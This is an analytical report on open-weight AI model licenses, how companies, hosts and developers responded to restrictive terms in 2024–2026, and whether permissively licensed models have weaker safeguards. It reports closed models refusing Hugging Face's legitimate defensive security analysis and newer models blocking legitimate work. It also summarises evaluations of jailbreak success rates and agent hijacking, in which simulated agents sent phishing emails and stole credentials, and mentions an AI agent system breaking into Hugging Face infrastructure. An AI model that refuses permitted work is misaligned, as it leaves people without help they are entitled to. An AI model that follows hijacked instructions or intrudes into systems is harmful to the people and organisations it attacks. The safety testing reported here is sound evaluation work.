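The strongest public reaction to a model license came from people who make images. Stability AI had released early versions of Stable Diffusion under RAIL licenses that allowed commercial use. In June 2024 it released Stable Diffusion 3 Medium for noncommercial use only and asked professional users to pay.

Civitai, a website where people share image models and derivatives, temporarily banned everything based on the new model. It worried that the terms gave Stability AI too much control over what others built, including the power to demand that they delete it. In July, Stability AI moved the same weights to a new license that allowed free commercial use by anyone with less than $1 million in annual revenue.

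Here an intermediary did reject a model because of its license, and the developer changed the terms within weeks. But users also complained that the model often drew people with mangled limbs, and Stability AI admitted that the model had not met expectations. Many users would probably have stayed with older models under any license.

Some of the alternatives also had restrictive licenses. FLUX.1, from a company founded by former Stability AI researchers, came out in August 2024 in two downloadable versions. The faster one had an Apache license, while the license for the higher-quality one barred commercial use of the model. In Longpre and colleagues' ranking of models created in the following year, a package of files for running FLUX.1 was third, with 1.2% of downloads.

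Two new copies of the 2022 model Stable Diffusion 1.5 together ranked higher, with 3.5%. Its license restricts some uses but does not ban commercial use. Stability AI's follow-up, Stable Diffusion 3.5, did not make the top ten. Image makers apparently objected much more to paying and to losing control of their derivatives than to use restrictions. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also runs on cheap hardware and has a large collection of add-ons, which would have kept it popular regardless of its license.

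### Stricter terms in 2026

In 2026, some developers loosened their licenses while others tightened them. Google and Meta adopted Apache 2.0. Interconnects reported that the Chinese company Tencent did the same in the summer, after using a restrictive custom license for its previous model. Several other Chinese developers added commercial restrictions to their best models.

The Chinese business article *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (Huxiu, 2026) and Brand and Lambert both describe the new terms. Most of the terms apply to "model as a service" businesses, which sell access to models they run. These businesses include hosts and companies that fine-tune models for customers.

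| Model | Released in 2026 | Who needs the developer's approval |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.7 | April | Any commercial user |
| MiniMax M3 | June | Companies whose product earns over $20 million a year |
| Kimi K3 | July | Model services whose company group has revenue above $20 million in any 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-Max | By late August | Model services and AI work assistants whose company group has revenue above $50 million |
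| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | August | Model services and AI work assistants of any size |
| GLM-5.3 | By early September | Model services whose company group has revenue above $10 billion in any 12 months |

Moonshot's terms changed the most clearly from one generation to the next. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the July 2025 license for Kimi K2 only required companies to display the model's name in products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Willison found the same condition on Kimi K2.5 in January 2026. K3's $20 million threshold for requiring an agreement is annual and counts revenue from all of a company's products. Huxiu points out that a startup with $19 million in revenue, all from selling access to K3, would need no agreement. A giant cloud company would need one before earning anything from the model. Internal use is exempt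 for all companies.

Alibaba's license for Qwen3.8-Max also protects Alibaba's own products. Its restriction covers "AI work assistants", which are coding and office tools, and the license lists Alibaba's Qoder and QwenWork as examples. It doesn't cover translation or shopping apps. The smaller Qwen3.8-27B still has an Apache license.

Interconnects' *Kimi K3* notes that Alibaba had previously kept its largest models closed and sold access through its cloud service. The restrictive license for Qwen3.8-Max therefore gave people weights that they could not have downloaded before, rather than replacing a more permissive license.

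Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT license, then wrote a custom license for GLM-5.3 that requires the largest model services to pass a security review. Huxiu reported that Z.ai released the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash under standard MIT terms on August 26. Brand and Lambert describe the custom license as applying to GLM-5.3 and list Flash separately without stating its license. The two accounts agree if the custom license covers only the larger model, which would match Alibaba's practice of keeping permissive licenses for its smaller models.

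Mistral had already split a model family this way. In December 2025 it released the coding model Devstral 2 under a modified MIT license that gives no rights to companies with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. It released Devstral Small 2 the same day under Apache 2.0.

Some new restrictions have reasons other than money. MiniMax's license for its video model H3 excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. According to Huxiu, a MiniMax representative attributed the US exclusion to a copyright lawsuit by Hollywood studios, and the company cited changing regulation for the others. Organizations in those places can apply for permission.

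### Whether users or hosts left

No published count shows users or hosts leaving any of these models because of the new terms. The best evidence on hosts is for Kimi K3, and so far it mostly shows them staying below the threshold or negotiating.

Most of the seven providers that offered K3 on OpenRouter at its release charged the same price as Moonshot. The chief executive of DigitalOcean, an American cloud company, confirmed a commercial agreement with Moonshot that includes technical help and early access to the next model. The Chinese firm Chinasoft International disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. According to Huxiu, Reuters reported in late August that Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google and wanted up to 30% of what they earned from K3.

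A month after the release, Moonshot was still in those talks to get K3 onto the three largest American cloud services. The license may have slowed the talks, though a cloud company might also hesitate over a Chinese model for political or security reasons. A customer who uses only approved models on one of those services would have had to choose another model in the meantime, even without having read K3's license.

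Many smaller hosts earn too little to have to negotiate a license. SiliconFlow, which Huxiu describes as China's largest independent seller of model access, had revenue of about $7.7 million in 2025, well under the thresholds for both K3 and Qwen3.8-Max. In China the thresholds mainly affect the cloud businesses of companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu.

MiniMax's license change is the best sign that a restriction can go too far. The M2.7 license required written permission for any commercial use. Two months later, the M3 license let companies below a revenue threshold use the model commercially if they displayed its name and notified MiniMax. Some users thanked the company for listening to their complaints about M2.7, while others still found the definition of commercial use vague. The change resembles the Stable Diffusion 3 dispute, in which a broad commercial ban also lasted only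 weeks. The MiniMax case shows that users complained and that the developer cared, but it doesn't show how many users had left.

A fall in MiniMax's downloads would have been hard to interpret anyway, because interest was already fading before M2.7 came out. M2.1, an earlier model, started with four times the downloads of the tenth-ranked model of its size and age, but by its third month its downloads were 22% below that model's.

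K3 presents the opposite problem, because a strong model can gain users despite its license. K3 ranked third on one general index of model quality and was the strongest open-weight model yet when Moonshot announced it in July. Demand was so high that Moonshot paused new subscriptions to its own service before releasing the weights. Later popularity would not rule out that the license reduced adoption, because K3 might have spread further under the MIT license.

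Developers may also tighten a license because demand is strong. Z.ai's first ChatGLM model was for noncommercial research, the next two allowed free commercial use after registration, and its main models from GLM-4.5 onward had MIT licenses. In the first quarter of 2026, Z.ai raised the price of its own service by 83%, and use still grew by 400%. A company with demand this strong can risk adding a restriction. Comparing downloads before and after would then make the restriction look harmless, or even helpful.

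DeepSeek, by contrast, released new weights for V4-Pro under the MIT license in August while raising the peak price of its own service from 6 to 27 yuan per million output tokens. Hosts can run the model without an agreement, and the price increase gives them more room to undercut DeepSeek. If some of them replace K3 with V4-Pro, the higher margin could explain the switch as well as the license could.

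It is too early to judge how American developers' looser licenses have affected downloads. Meta's models averaged about 30 million Hugging Face downloads a month in 2026 up to mid-August, slightly more than Llama had been gaining before, but most of that period came before Meta's latest releases. A company that drops Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3 over its license terms can now choose among permissively licensed models from Google, Meta and DeepSeek. In 2025, companies avoiding restrictive licenses often moved from an American model to a Chinese one, but by late 2026 they could also be moving from a Chinese model to an American one.

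## How companies and developers respond to license terms

Download counts don't show why people chose a model. Surveys could, but the main company surveys of 2025 and 2026 include little about licenses. Better evidence comes from lawyers, audits of published code and arguments on developer forums, although each covers a different group of users.

### What the surveys asked

Two venture capital firms surveyed business buyers. Menlo Ventures (2025) questioned 150 technical decision-makers at startups and at companies with 5,000 or more employees. Andreessen Horowitz questioned 100 senior executives at companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*). In May 2026, the research firm SlashData and Mozilla surveyed 1,494 developers who were adding AI features to applications (SlashData, *Open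 models lead developer adoption at 79%*).

| Survey | Sponsor's stake | Main obstacles to open models | Findings on licenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | Invests in Anthropic | Weaker performance, difficult deployment, Chinese origin | None |
| Wang and colleagues | Invests in OpenAI | Pace of improvement in closed models, too few AI staff, data security | None |
| SlashData and Mozilla | Mozilla promotes open source AI | Computing costs, security and compliance, maintenance | 31% of buyers prioritize licensing terms |

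Neither investor published its questions, so licenses may not have been among the possible answers. An outside firm picked the executives from its own database, so they were not a random sample, and Wang and colleagues warn that companies with more advanced AI use may be overrepresented.

The 31% figure, which comes from a SlashData analyst quoted in Mozilla's announcement of the results, is the only one in these surveys that concerns licenses directly. The announcement omits the wording of the question, and it doesn't define "buyer" or make clear whether the question was about open models. A buyer who cares about licensing terms might want a permissive license, a closed vendor's contract with legal guarantees, or just a lower fee. "Licensing" often means price in this market. Tech Newsday's *Open Source AI Adoption Surges With Cost Savings* (2025), reporting on a Linux Foundation study,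 described small businesses as using open models to avoid "costly licensing". At most, the 31% suggests that a sizable minority of buyers consider licensing terms, and it doesn't measure how many users a license deters.

The same survey asked developers what they found difficult about open models. Licensing is not among the ten challenges Mozilla published, which are based on answers from 1,411 developers. The top two were high computing costs (27%) and security, privacy or compliance concerns (26%). Some developers may have counted worries about licenses as compliance concerns. But developers who had stopped using open models cited compliance about as often as those who still used them, though they were more likely to cite operational problems. If licenses had driven many of them away, they should have cited compliance more often too. The comparison misses anyone who rejected a model because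 of its license before ever using it.

Licenses are more prominent in research on open source software generally. Ubuntu's summary of a 2025 Linux Foundation survey lists licensing and intellectual property concerns among the main barriers to wider adoption. Those concerns include copyleft, though, which few AI models use.

### How legal review blocks a model

Company lawyers know the Apache and MIT licenses well, but they have to read a custom license from the beginning. *Unlocking the Weights* (2026), a guide for companies and their general counsel by the law firm Cooley, warns that open-weight models often come with "bespoke contractual terms". These may cover commercial use, redistribution, attribution and what a company's own customers can do. The guide advises companies to check the legal terms as well as the model's technical performance.

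TechTarget's *A legal minefield* advises IT managers to list every open-weight model their company uses, separate the standard licenses from the custom ones, and get a legal review of any custom license before deployment. Richard Fontana, a lawyer at Red Hat, told TechTarget that the use restrictions in these licenses may be well intended but are "difficult to interpret". Red Hat sells open source software, so Fontana has a professional reason to prefer standard licenses, but the "Good, not Evil" clause did cause similar trouble at Apache.

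A legal review can deter people even when the lawyers would have approved the model. An engineer with a deadline may choose an Apache-licensed model because it needs no review, and the company would then have no record of a rejected request. This should happen most often when the models are similar in quality, because a much better model is worth the wait.

Custom terms also create work for the developer. Michael Dolan of the Linux Foundation, which publishes the OpenMDW license, told TechTarget that he thinks NVIDIA adopted it partly to avoid answering so many questions about its own terms. If he is right, some users asked about NVIDIA's old license instead of simply switching to another model. Google likewise promoted Gemma 4's Apache license as providing "well-understood terms".

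These accounts explain how a license could stop a company from using a model, but they include no data on how often this happens. Law firms also earn money from license reviews, so their warnings may overstate the risk. The best evidence would be large companies' internal approval records, which would show how many requests lawyers refused, what engineers used instead, and how long the other requests took.

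### When a permissive license isn't enough

In a May 2025 Interconnects article, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote that Western companies were avoiding permissively licensed Chinese models. Companies often encouraged staff to experiment with Qwen and DeepSeek, he wrote, but hesitated to put them into products. Many cloud providers had rushed to host the models, but fewer customers than expected were building on them.

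According to Lambert, companies mostly feared what Chinese models might produce. They worried about subtle Chinese influence on their business systems and hidden security flaws in code the models wrote. Neither running a model on the company's own machines nor an MIT license removes these worries. Lambert thought Chinese developers could not fully reassure these companies without releasing their training data.

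Menlo Ventures' figures are consistent with this. In mid-2025, Llama handled 9% of the AI work at the companies the firm surveyed and DeepSeek handled 1%, even though DeepSeek had released R1 under the MIT license that January. But Menlo Ventures described a reluctance to use services run by Chinese companies, which would receive the users' data. Lambert's claim, which rested on hearsay, also covered downloaded weights.

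By August 2026, some companies had become less cautious. Nolan (2026) reported in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* that Thomson Reuters had moved some document review from Claude, Anthropic's closed model, to a model it built from Qwen. Its chief technology officer said that companies did not need ever larger and more expensive models to get useful results. Harvey, which sells AI tools for legal work, built its new model on Kimi K3. It had previously customized closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

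Harvey moved from closed services to Kimi K3, an open-weight model whose license includes a commercial restriction. Harvey specializes in legal work, so it is unlikely to have overlooked the terms. It said its model outperformed leading American systems on complex legal tasks, and it apparently considered that advantage worth meeting the license's requirements.

### Where deterred companies go

The critics' second premise holds only if companies that reject a model because of its license choose a permissively licensed one instead. None of these surveys asked companies what they did after rejecting a license, so the best available evidence is which models companies use in general.

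In mid-2025, companies and developers mostly used closed services. Open models accounted for 13% of AI work in the Menlo Ventures survey, down from 19% six months earlier. One respondent's company tested Llama and DeepSeek early on but later ran everything on closed models because the open ones "couldn't keep up" on performance. The company dropped both open models, so it wasn't avoiding Llama's license in particular.

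Economists often start by assuming that customers who leave a product spread across the remaining products in proportion to market share. Llama had 9% of the work and other open models had about 4%, which is 4 points of the remaining 91%. Under this assumption, the diversion ratio from Llama to other open models would be 4/91, or about 4%, and nearly everyone else leaving Llama would go to a closed service.

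The true ratio was almost certainly higher, because a company that chose Llama so it could fine-tune the weights or keep its data in-house would look first for another model it could download. But the estimate shows how much the second premise depends on those companies differing from the rest of the market.

Large companies have other reasons to choose closed products. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, over a third preferred closed models. For AI applications, 65% preferred to buy from established suppliers when they could, partly because procurement was simpler. If a company rejects Llama to save its lawyers time, the easiest replacement may be a product from an existing supplier.

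SlashData found that among professional developers who used closed models, 54% at small businesses and 73% at large enterprises had them in production, meaning in real use rather than testing. For open models, the figures were 53% and 57%. SlashData attributes the lower figure for open models at large enterprises to the difficulty of running and maintaining them, which respondents complained about directly. Legal review is another possible explanation, since large companies have more lawyers.

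Open models became a more likely choice for customers switching models during 2026. At Vercel, which routes customers' requests to many models, open-weight models handled 7% of text in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports these Vercel figures and attributes the models' popularity to cost and flexibility. At the August share, the same proportional assumption would make a customer who leaves one open-weight model about as likely to pick another as to pick a closed one.

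But a few heavy users can produce most of the text. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers had an open-weight model in production in June, when such models handled 29% of the text. Nolan, citing data from Ramp, which tracks business spending, reports that 6.1% of businesses that bought AI in July paid for a platform serving open models, while 43.5% paid Anthropic and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Ramp's figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own computers.

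Some companies may respond to a license without visibly switching models. Half of the developers in the SlashData survey used both open and closed models. If lawyers objected to an open model, these developers could send more work to a closed model they already paid for. In the Menlo Ventures survey, only 11% of customers had changed suppliers outright in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier.

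In 2025, a typical large company that rejected a model was most likely to replace it with a closed service, which counts against the second premise. The premise is more plausible for startups, companies that fine-tune their own models, and anyone choosing a model in late 2026.

### What developers do with the terms

Programmers who publish their own software rarely have a lawyer to review a model's license. RedMonk's *The State of Open Source Licensing in 2026* (2026) describes a 2012 argument that open source had become so successful that people took its licenses for granted and ignored them.

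In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI models' license terms carry over to software that uses the models. They collected records for 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets on Hugging Face, then searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, for about 9,100 of the more popular models. They excluded files that mentioned a model without loading it. This left about 136,000 GitHub projects, which together used 6,999 models.

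The researchers then compared each model's license with the license of each project that used it. They could classify both licenses for 362,424 of these pairs, and the two licenses conflicted in 35.5% of them. In most of the conflicts, the model had a license written for AI, often with use restrictions, and the project had a permissive license. Only 0.4% of projects that used models with AI-specific licenses kept the same type of license, compared with 25.3% of projects that used models with copyleft licenses.

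The 35.5% conflict rate measures whether projects kept the original license terms, not whether they used models in forbidden ways. A programmer who builds a recipe app with Llama and publishes it under the MIT license may have dropped Meta's terms without using the model for anything Meta prohibits. The rate also depends on the researchers' assumption that AI licenses require projects to pass on the original terms. When they applied two existing sets of rules designed for ordinary software, the rate fell to 1.1% and 3.2%.

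Jewitt and colleagues correctly argue that the older rules miss obligations specific to AI licenses, but their own rule may be too strict for many projects. Code that downloads Llama doesn't contain Llama's weights, so its author can put an MIT license on the code without claiming to relicense the model. Some of the projects counted as conflicts may therefore have broken no terms.

A later audit, *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026), suggests that carelessness explains much of the rest. It covered models, datasets and applications under permissive licenses, which require little more than keeping the license text and copyright notice. Even when a model came with both, only 5.75% of the applications that used it kept the notice. Publishers were careless too, since 95.8% of the permissively labeled models lacked the full license text. Developers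 who ignore such easy conditions probably drop use restrictions out of carelessness as well, rather than because they object to them.

The 2025 audit also offers some evidence on the critics' first premise. Models with AI-specific licenses made up 19% of the licensed models on Hugging Face but appeared in at least 30% of the pairs that the researchers could classify, so developers were clearly not avoiding them in large numbers. However, the search covered only popular models, and some of these might have been even more popular under looser terms.

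### Why ignoring a license works both ways

License restrictions neither prevent misuse by developers who never read them nor push those developers to another model. In the formula for displaced harm, the share of users deterred (d) is zero for these developers, so the change in harm is zero whatever the alternative model is like. The same is true of developers who read the terms and knowingly break them.

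Low awareness of license terms weakens both the case for use restrictions and the case against them. As a hypothetical example, suppose 1,000 developers want to use a model and 900 never look at its license. Only the other 100 can react to the terms. If 20 of them leave, the license has deterred 2% of all the developers, and at most 20 can move to a less safe model. The license might also improve the behavior of the 80 who read it and stayed.

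A critic can argue both that most people ignore licenses and that licenses drive users away, but only if the two claims are about different people. For example, hobbyists might ignore the terms while companies switch to other models. In that case, the critic can't count hobbyists among the users who were driven away.

License terms can get lost when a model is built into an application. Someone who downloads an application with an MIT license may never learn that it runs on a model with a use policy, and would then have no reason to obey the policy or look for a different application. A license can still affect people who never see it, however, if its terms lead a cloud provider not to offer the model.

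### What forum users said

Some people notice and discuss license changes. People argued at length on several forums about MiniMax's April 2026 license for its M2.7 model, which banned commercial use without written permission.

In a discussion on the model's Hugging Face page, a user asked whether someone who used M2.7 to write a commercial application would need permission. Another complained that the files had carried a more reasonable license until about six hours before the release. Someone called the model unusable in commercial settings "for any reason". Another argued that if a volunteer fixed a Linux bug with M2.7, every company running Linux would end up with illegal code. This reading is extreme, but it shows how broadly people may interpret an unclear definition of commercial use.

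Ryan Lee, a MiniMax employee, replied that the company was trying to deal with hosts that ran poor versions of its models and damaged its reputation. Users suggested that MiniMax enforce its trademark instead. Lee also wrote that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that a backlash would make the next release harder to defend. If that is accurate, MiniMax might have kept M2.7 closed if it had not used a restrictive license.

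People in the discussion complained and made plans, but no one confirmed leaving MiniMax because of the license. The closest was a user who liked the model and had the hardware to run it, but wrote that the uncertainty "means I may need to seek other options", without naming any. On NVIDIA's developer forum, in *MiniMax M2.5 released (not available on HuggingFace as of now)*, someone warned everyone to read the new license and proposed that the community try to recreate M2.7's improvements using the earlier M2.5. Anyone who did so would still have been using a MiniMax model. In another online discussion, a programmer did report switching from MiniMax to Claude, but the reason was that MiniMax's model kept ignoring parts of its instructions.

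In a second discussion on Hugging Face, the main complaint was that MiniMax had called the model "open source", and some users told the critics to be grateful for a free model. One user later asked MiniMax to apply the license of its next model, M3, to M2.7 so that the user could work with it professionally. This user seems to have been waiting for a better license rather than switching to another model. M3's license still restricts larger businesses, so the user would apparently accept a commercial restriction with a reasonable threshold.

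Another commenter claimed that a "terrible license" had kept Gemma 3 from getting the attention its quality deserved, and that Google had adopted the Apache license for this reason. The commenter gave no supporting figures.

Most of the anger over M2.7's license was about its commercial terms. Users mentioned its list of five prohibited activities much less often, mainly to point out that the list also applied to personal use. The dispute over Stable Diffusion 3 followed the same pattern.

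Forum users are a poor sample of everyone who uses these models. People who never read the license, or who read it and found it acceptable, have little reason to post about it, and company lawyers are unlikely to post their decisions. Some of the M2.7 commenters owned machines with hundreds of gigabytes of graphics memory, far more than a typical user has. Judging by forum posts would therefore probably overestimate how many users a license deters, although the posts are useful for finding out which clauses cause trouble.

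Researchers could check whether the people who complained about a license later switched models. Many forum users comment and publish derivatives under the same Hugging Face account, so researchers could compare the models they adapted before and after a license change. This would reveal some switching, though only among people who make derivatives.

### A switch caused by refusals

Some users leave a model because it refuses their requests, which can be mistaken for an effect of licensing. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure. The company's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

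Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the team first tried to analyze the attack with leading closed models. This required sending them large amounts of real attack code, and their safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. Fortune (2026) identified the closed models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

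GLM-5.2 has an MIT license, so a count of users' moves might include Hugging Face's choice as a switch to a permissively licensed Chinese model. But Hugging Face did not give the license as a reason for its choice. The team could still have used GLM-5.2 if its license had restricted some uses but allowed defensive security work. A model that refused the same requests would not have helped the team, whatever its license.

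Privacy was another reason for the team to prefer a model it could run itself. The log contained references to stolen credentials, and using GLM-5.2 kept this material on the company's systems. Hugging Face described this as a second benefit, so refusals were the immediate cause of the switch, but privacy might have led to the same choice.

The switch also helped the defenders. Hugging Face said that AI analysis let it do in hours what would usually take days. It said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other organizations to have a capable model vetted and ready before an attack. A company under attack has little time for legal review, so a model with a standard license could be more likely to be chosen.

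Refusals don't always lead people to open-weight models. SC Media quoted Krell, a security specialist at Suzu Labs, who was still using Opus 4.6, an older closed model from Anthropic, because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate work.

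## Whether permissively licensed models have weaker safeguards

The third premise is that people who avoid a restrictive license end up with a less safe model. Some permissively licensed models do have weak safeguards, but others compare well with closed services, and several restrictively licensed models do badly. A model's developer is a better guide to its safeguards than its license is. The evidence is patchy because the testers were not trying to compare licenses, and many compared open-weight models with closed services rather than with each other.

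### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI sent openly malicious requests along with a common "jailbreak", a prompt written to get past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, responded to 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives a range of 5% to 12% for the American models. In an earlier test by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, R1 blocked none of 50 jailbreak prompts (Fortune, 2025).

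CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the attacker's instructions than agents built on leading American models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

All three DeepSeek models have the MIT license, so a permissive license can go with weak safeguards. But the evaluation can't show whether the license affected the safeguards. CAISI chose the models by country, and the Commerce Secretary presented the results as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI". Three of the American models were closed services, and the fourth, gpt-oss, has an Apache license. The test therefore included no open-weight model with a restrictive license, the kind that a user avoiding Llama's terms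 would be switching from. CAISI's announcement also gives no separate jailbreak score for gpt-oss. If gpt-oss did about as well as the other American models, there were permissively licensed models at both ends of the results.

### Tests of permissively licensed models

DeepSeek's later V4-Pro, also under the MIT license, did much better on direct requests but no better against jailbreaks. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes tests in which the research group FAR.AI asked the model for help with cyberattacks, terrorism, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model refused every direct request, but with any of three jailbreaks it complied at least 98% of the time in every area. One of the jailbreaks was already public, had been written for an earlier DeepSeek model, and took about 15 minutes to apply. The researchers tested no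 other model for comparison.

Z.ai's GLM-5.2 has the same MIT license and had more mixed results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers with no added filters, and compared the model with other Chinese open-weight models and with closed American services, which kept their usual filters.

- On 30 malicious requests about cyberattacks, GLM-5.2 refused most, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
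- On ten longer tasks that involved building software exploits, without an openly malicious purpose, it never refused.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.
- None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. Against attacks that an automated system kept refining, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones.

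GLM-5.2 appeared more robust than DeepSeek V4, although both have the same license. CAISI's tests used only prompts, and CAISI notes that anyone running the model can get around its safeguards in other ways.

OpenAI's gpt-oss and Google's Gemma 4 are the clearest counterexamples to the third premise. Both have an Apache license, and their developers documented safety work on them. In August 2026, the test suite *aiXamine* (2026) scored the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 at 75.2 for resisting adversarial prompts. Of the closed services it covered, only Gemini 3 scored higher, and most scored between 61 and 72. Part of this score reflects whether small changes to a text disrupt a model's answers, so it isn't purely a measure of safeguards.

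In the same tests, the two gpt-oss models did poorly on one set of harmless questions that models often refuse by mistake. The restrictively licensed Llama 3.3 70B was the open-weight model most willing to answer harmless questions. Refusing harmless questions is the opposite fault from the one the critics expect of a permissively licensed model.

There is less evidence on Mistral. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) included the Apache-licensed Mistral 7B partly because its documentation gives few details of any safety training. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, so it is a poor guide to the safeguards someone switching to Mistral today would get.

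### Tests of restrictively licensed models

Kimi K3 has a commercial restriction, but its safeguards did little to stop offensive hacking when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI jointly tested it in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the safeguards did not prevent the model from trying to build exploits or attack a simulated company network. The agencies ran only a limited set of cyber tests, so K3's safeguards may work better in other areas.

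GLM-5.3 also has a commercial restriction. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (September 2026) that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude and competes with Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3.

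The comparison with Claude partly reflects the difference between open and closed models. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) explains that two of the three techniques require access that Anthropic does not give its customers. The third needed only a misleading prompt, and it still worked on GLM-5.3 in 64% of attempts. Z.ai had done some safety work, delaying the weights for two weeks to finish safety testing and strengthen the model.

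These two licenses mainly protect the developers' income, and there is little reason to expect models with such terms to be better at refusing harmful requests. The third premise is more plausible for use restrictions, because a developer that lists forbidden uses may also train its model to refuse them, as Klyman observed of Llama 2.

### A test that covers both kinds of license

The best support for the premise comes from *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (March 2026). It measured how often models gave harmful responses when users asked them to do a harmless task with harmful material.

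| Model | License | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---:|
| Llama 3 8B | Use and commercial restrictions | 4.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | Use and commercial restrictions | 8.7% |
| Gemma 7B (first generation) | Use restrictions | 11.8% |
| Vicuna 7B | Llama 2's terms, as a derivative | 43.2% |
| Qwen3-VL 30B | Apache 2.0 | 43.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed service | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed service | 35.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed service | 38.9% |
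| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Closed service | 44.8% |

Qwen gave harmful responses about ten times as often as Llama 3. A user who switched from Llama 3 to Qwen because of the license would have moved to a less safeguarded model, as the critics fear.

But Vicuna did almost as badly as Qwen. Outside researchers made it by fine-tuning Llama 2, so Meta's use policy still applies to it, yet it gave harmful responses five times as often as Meta's own Llama 2 chat model.

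The models' ages also complicate the comparison. The Llama and Gemma models came out in 2023 and 2024, while Qwen3-VL came out in 2025. GPT-5.2 did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, possibly because developers have tried to reduce needless refusals. If Alibaba did the same, some of the gap between Qwen and Llama reflects a change in industry practice. The test also included only one permissively licensed model, so it can't separate the effect of the Apache license from the effect of Alibaba's choices.

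### Whether license or developer predicts safeguards

*Who Judges the Judges?* (September 2026) shows the developer's role more clearly. It compared four Chinese open-weight models on 9,415 cases in Chinese. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 produced substantially fewer unsafe answers than DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, even though Qwen3.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 both have permissive licenses. Kimi K2.5, whose license requires very large commercial products to display its name, gave the most unsafe answers, at 28.4%.

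Qwen's good result here and its poor result in the March test are hard to compare because the models, tasks and languages differed. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), an audit of 21 open-weight models, warns that models such as Qwen and DeepSeek may refuse differently in their native languages than in English.

Developers that changed their licenses offer another comparison. Moonshot moved from a light condition on Kimi K2.5 to a much stricter commercial license on K3, and testers found serious weaknesses in both. Google loosened its terms by replacing Gemma's use restrictions with Apache 2.0, and Gemma 4 then led the open-weight models in *aiXamine*'s adversarial tests. DeepSeek's models remained easy to jailbreak from R1 in early 2025 to V4-Pro in 2026. Testers did not run the same tests before and after the license change in any of these cases, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

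Safety documentation also varies by developer, though it is a weak guide to how a model behaves. Chae and colleagues found that model cards from the same developer tend to be similar, and that a model's download count explained less than 1% of the variation in how much its card covered governance topics.

Even a model's developer is an imperfect guide to how well the model is safeguarded. GLM-5.2's safeguards were strong against public hijacking attacks but weak on exploit development, and DeepSeek V4-Pro refused everything until someone used a jailbreak, after which it refused almost nothing. A developer's smallest models may also be less protected than its large ones. According to the February study of prompt attacks, a model with 1 billion parameters has less capacity to learn both language and refusals.

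A third possibility is that the developer's country matters most. A Just Security article advocating US action against Chinese AI developers describes the safeguards of Chinese models as "consistently weak" and notes that one DeepSeek model complied with every request CAISI made for help with hacking and scams. CAISI's tests show Chinese models trailing American ones in several areas, but the differences among DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are too large for country alone to explain.

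In 2025, the best-known restrictive licenses were on American models, and many of the leading permissive ones were on Chinese models. If American developers trained their models to refuse more, models with restrictive licenses would have tended to have better safeguards even if the licenses had no effect. By late 2026, this licensing pattern had partly reversed. A company that rejects Kimi K3, a Chinese model, over its license terms and chooses Gemma 4 or gpt-oss, which are American, probably gets stronger safeguards.

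Which permissively licensed models people use matters as much as how strong the average one's safeguards are, and gpt-oss has been a popular choice. According to CAISI, Moonshot's K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads one month after release as gpt-oss had at the same point.

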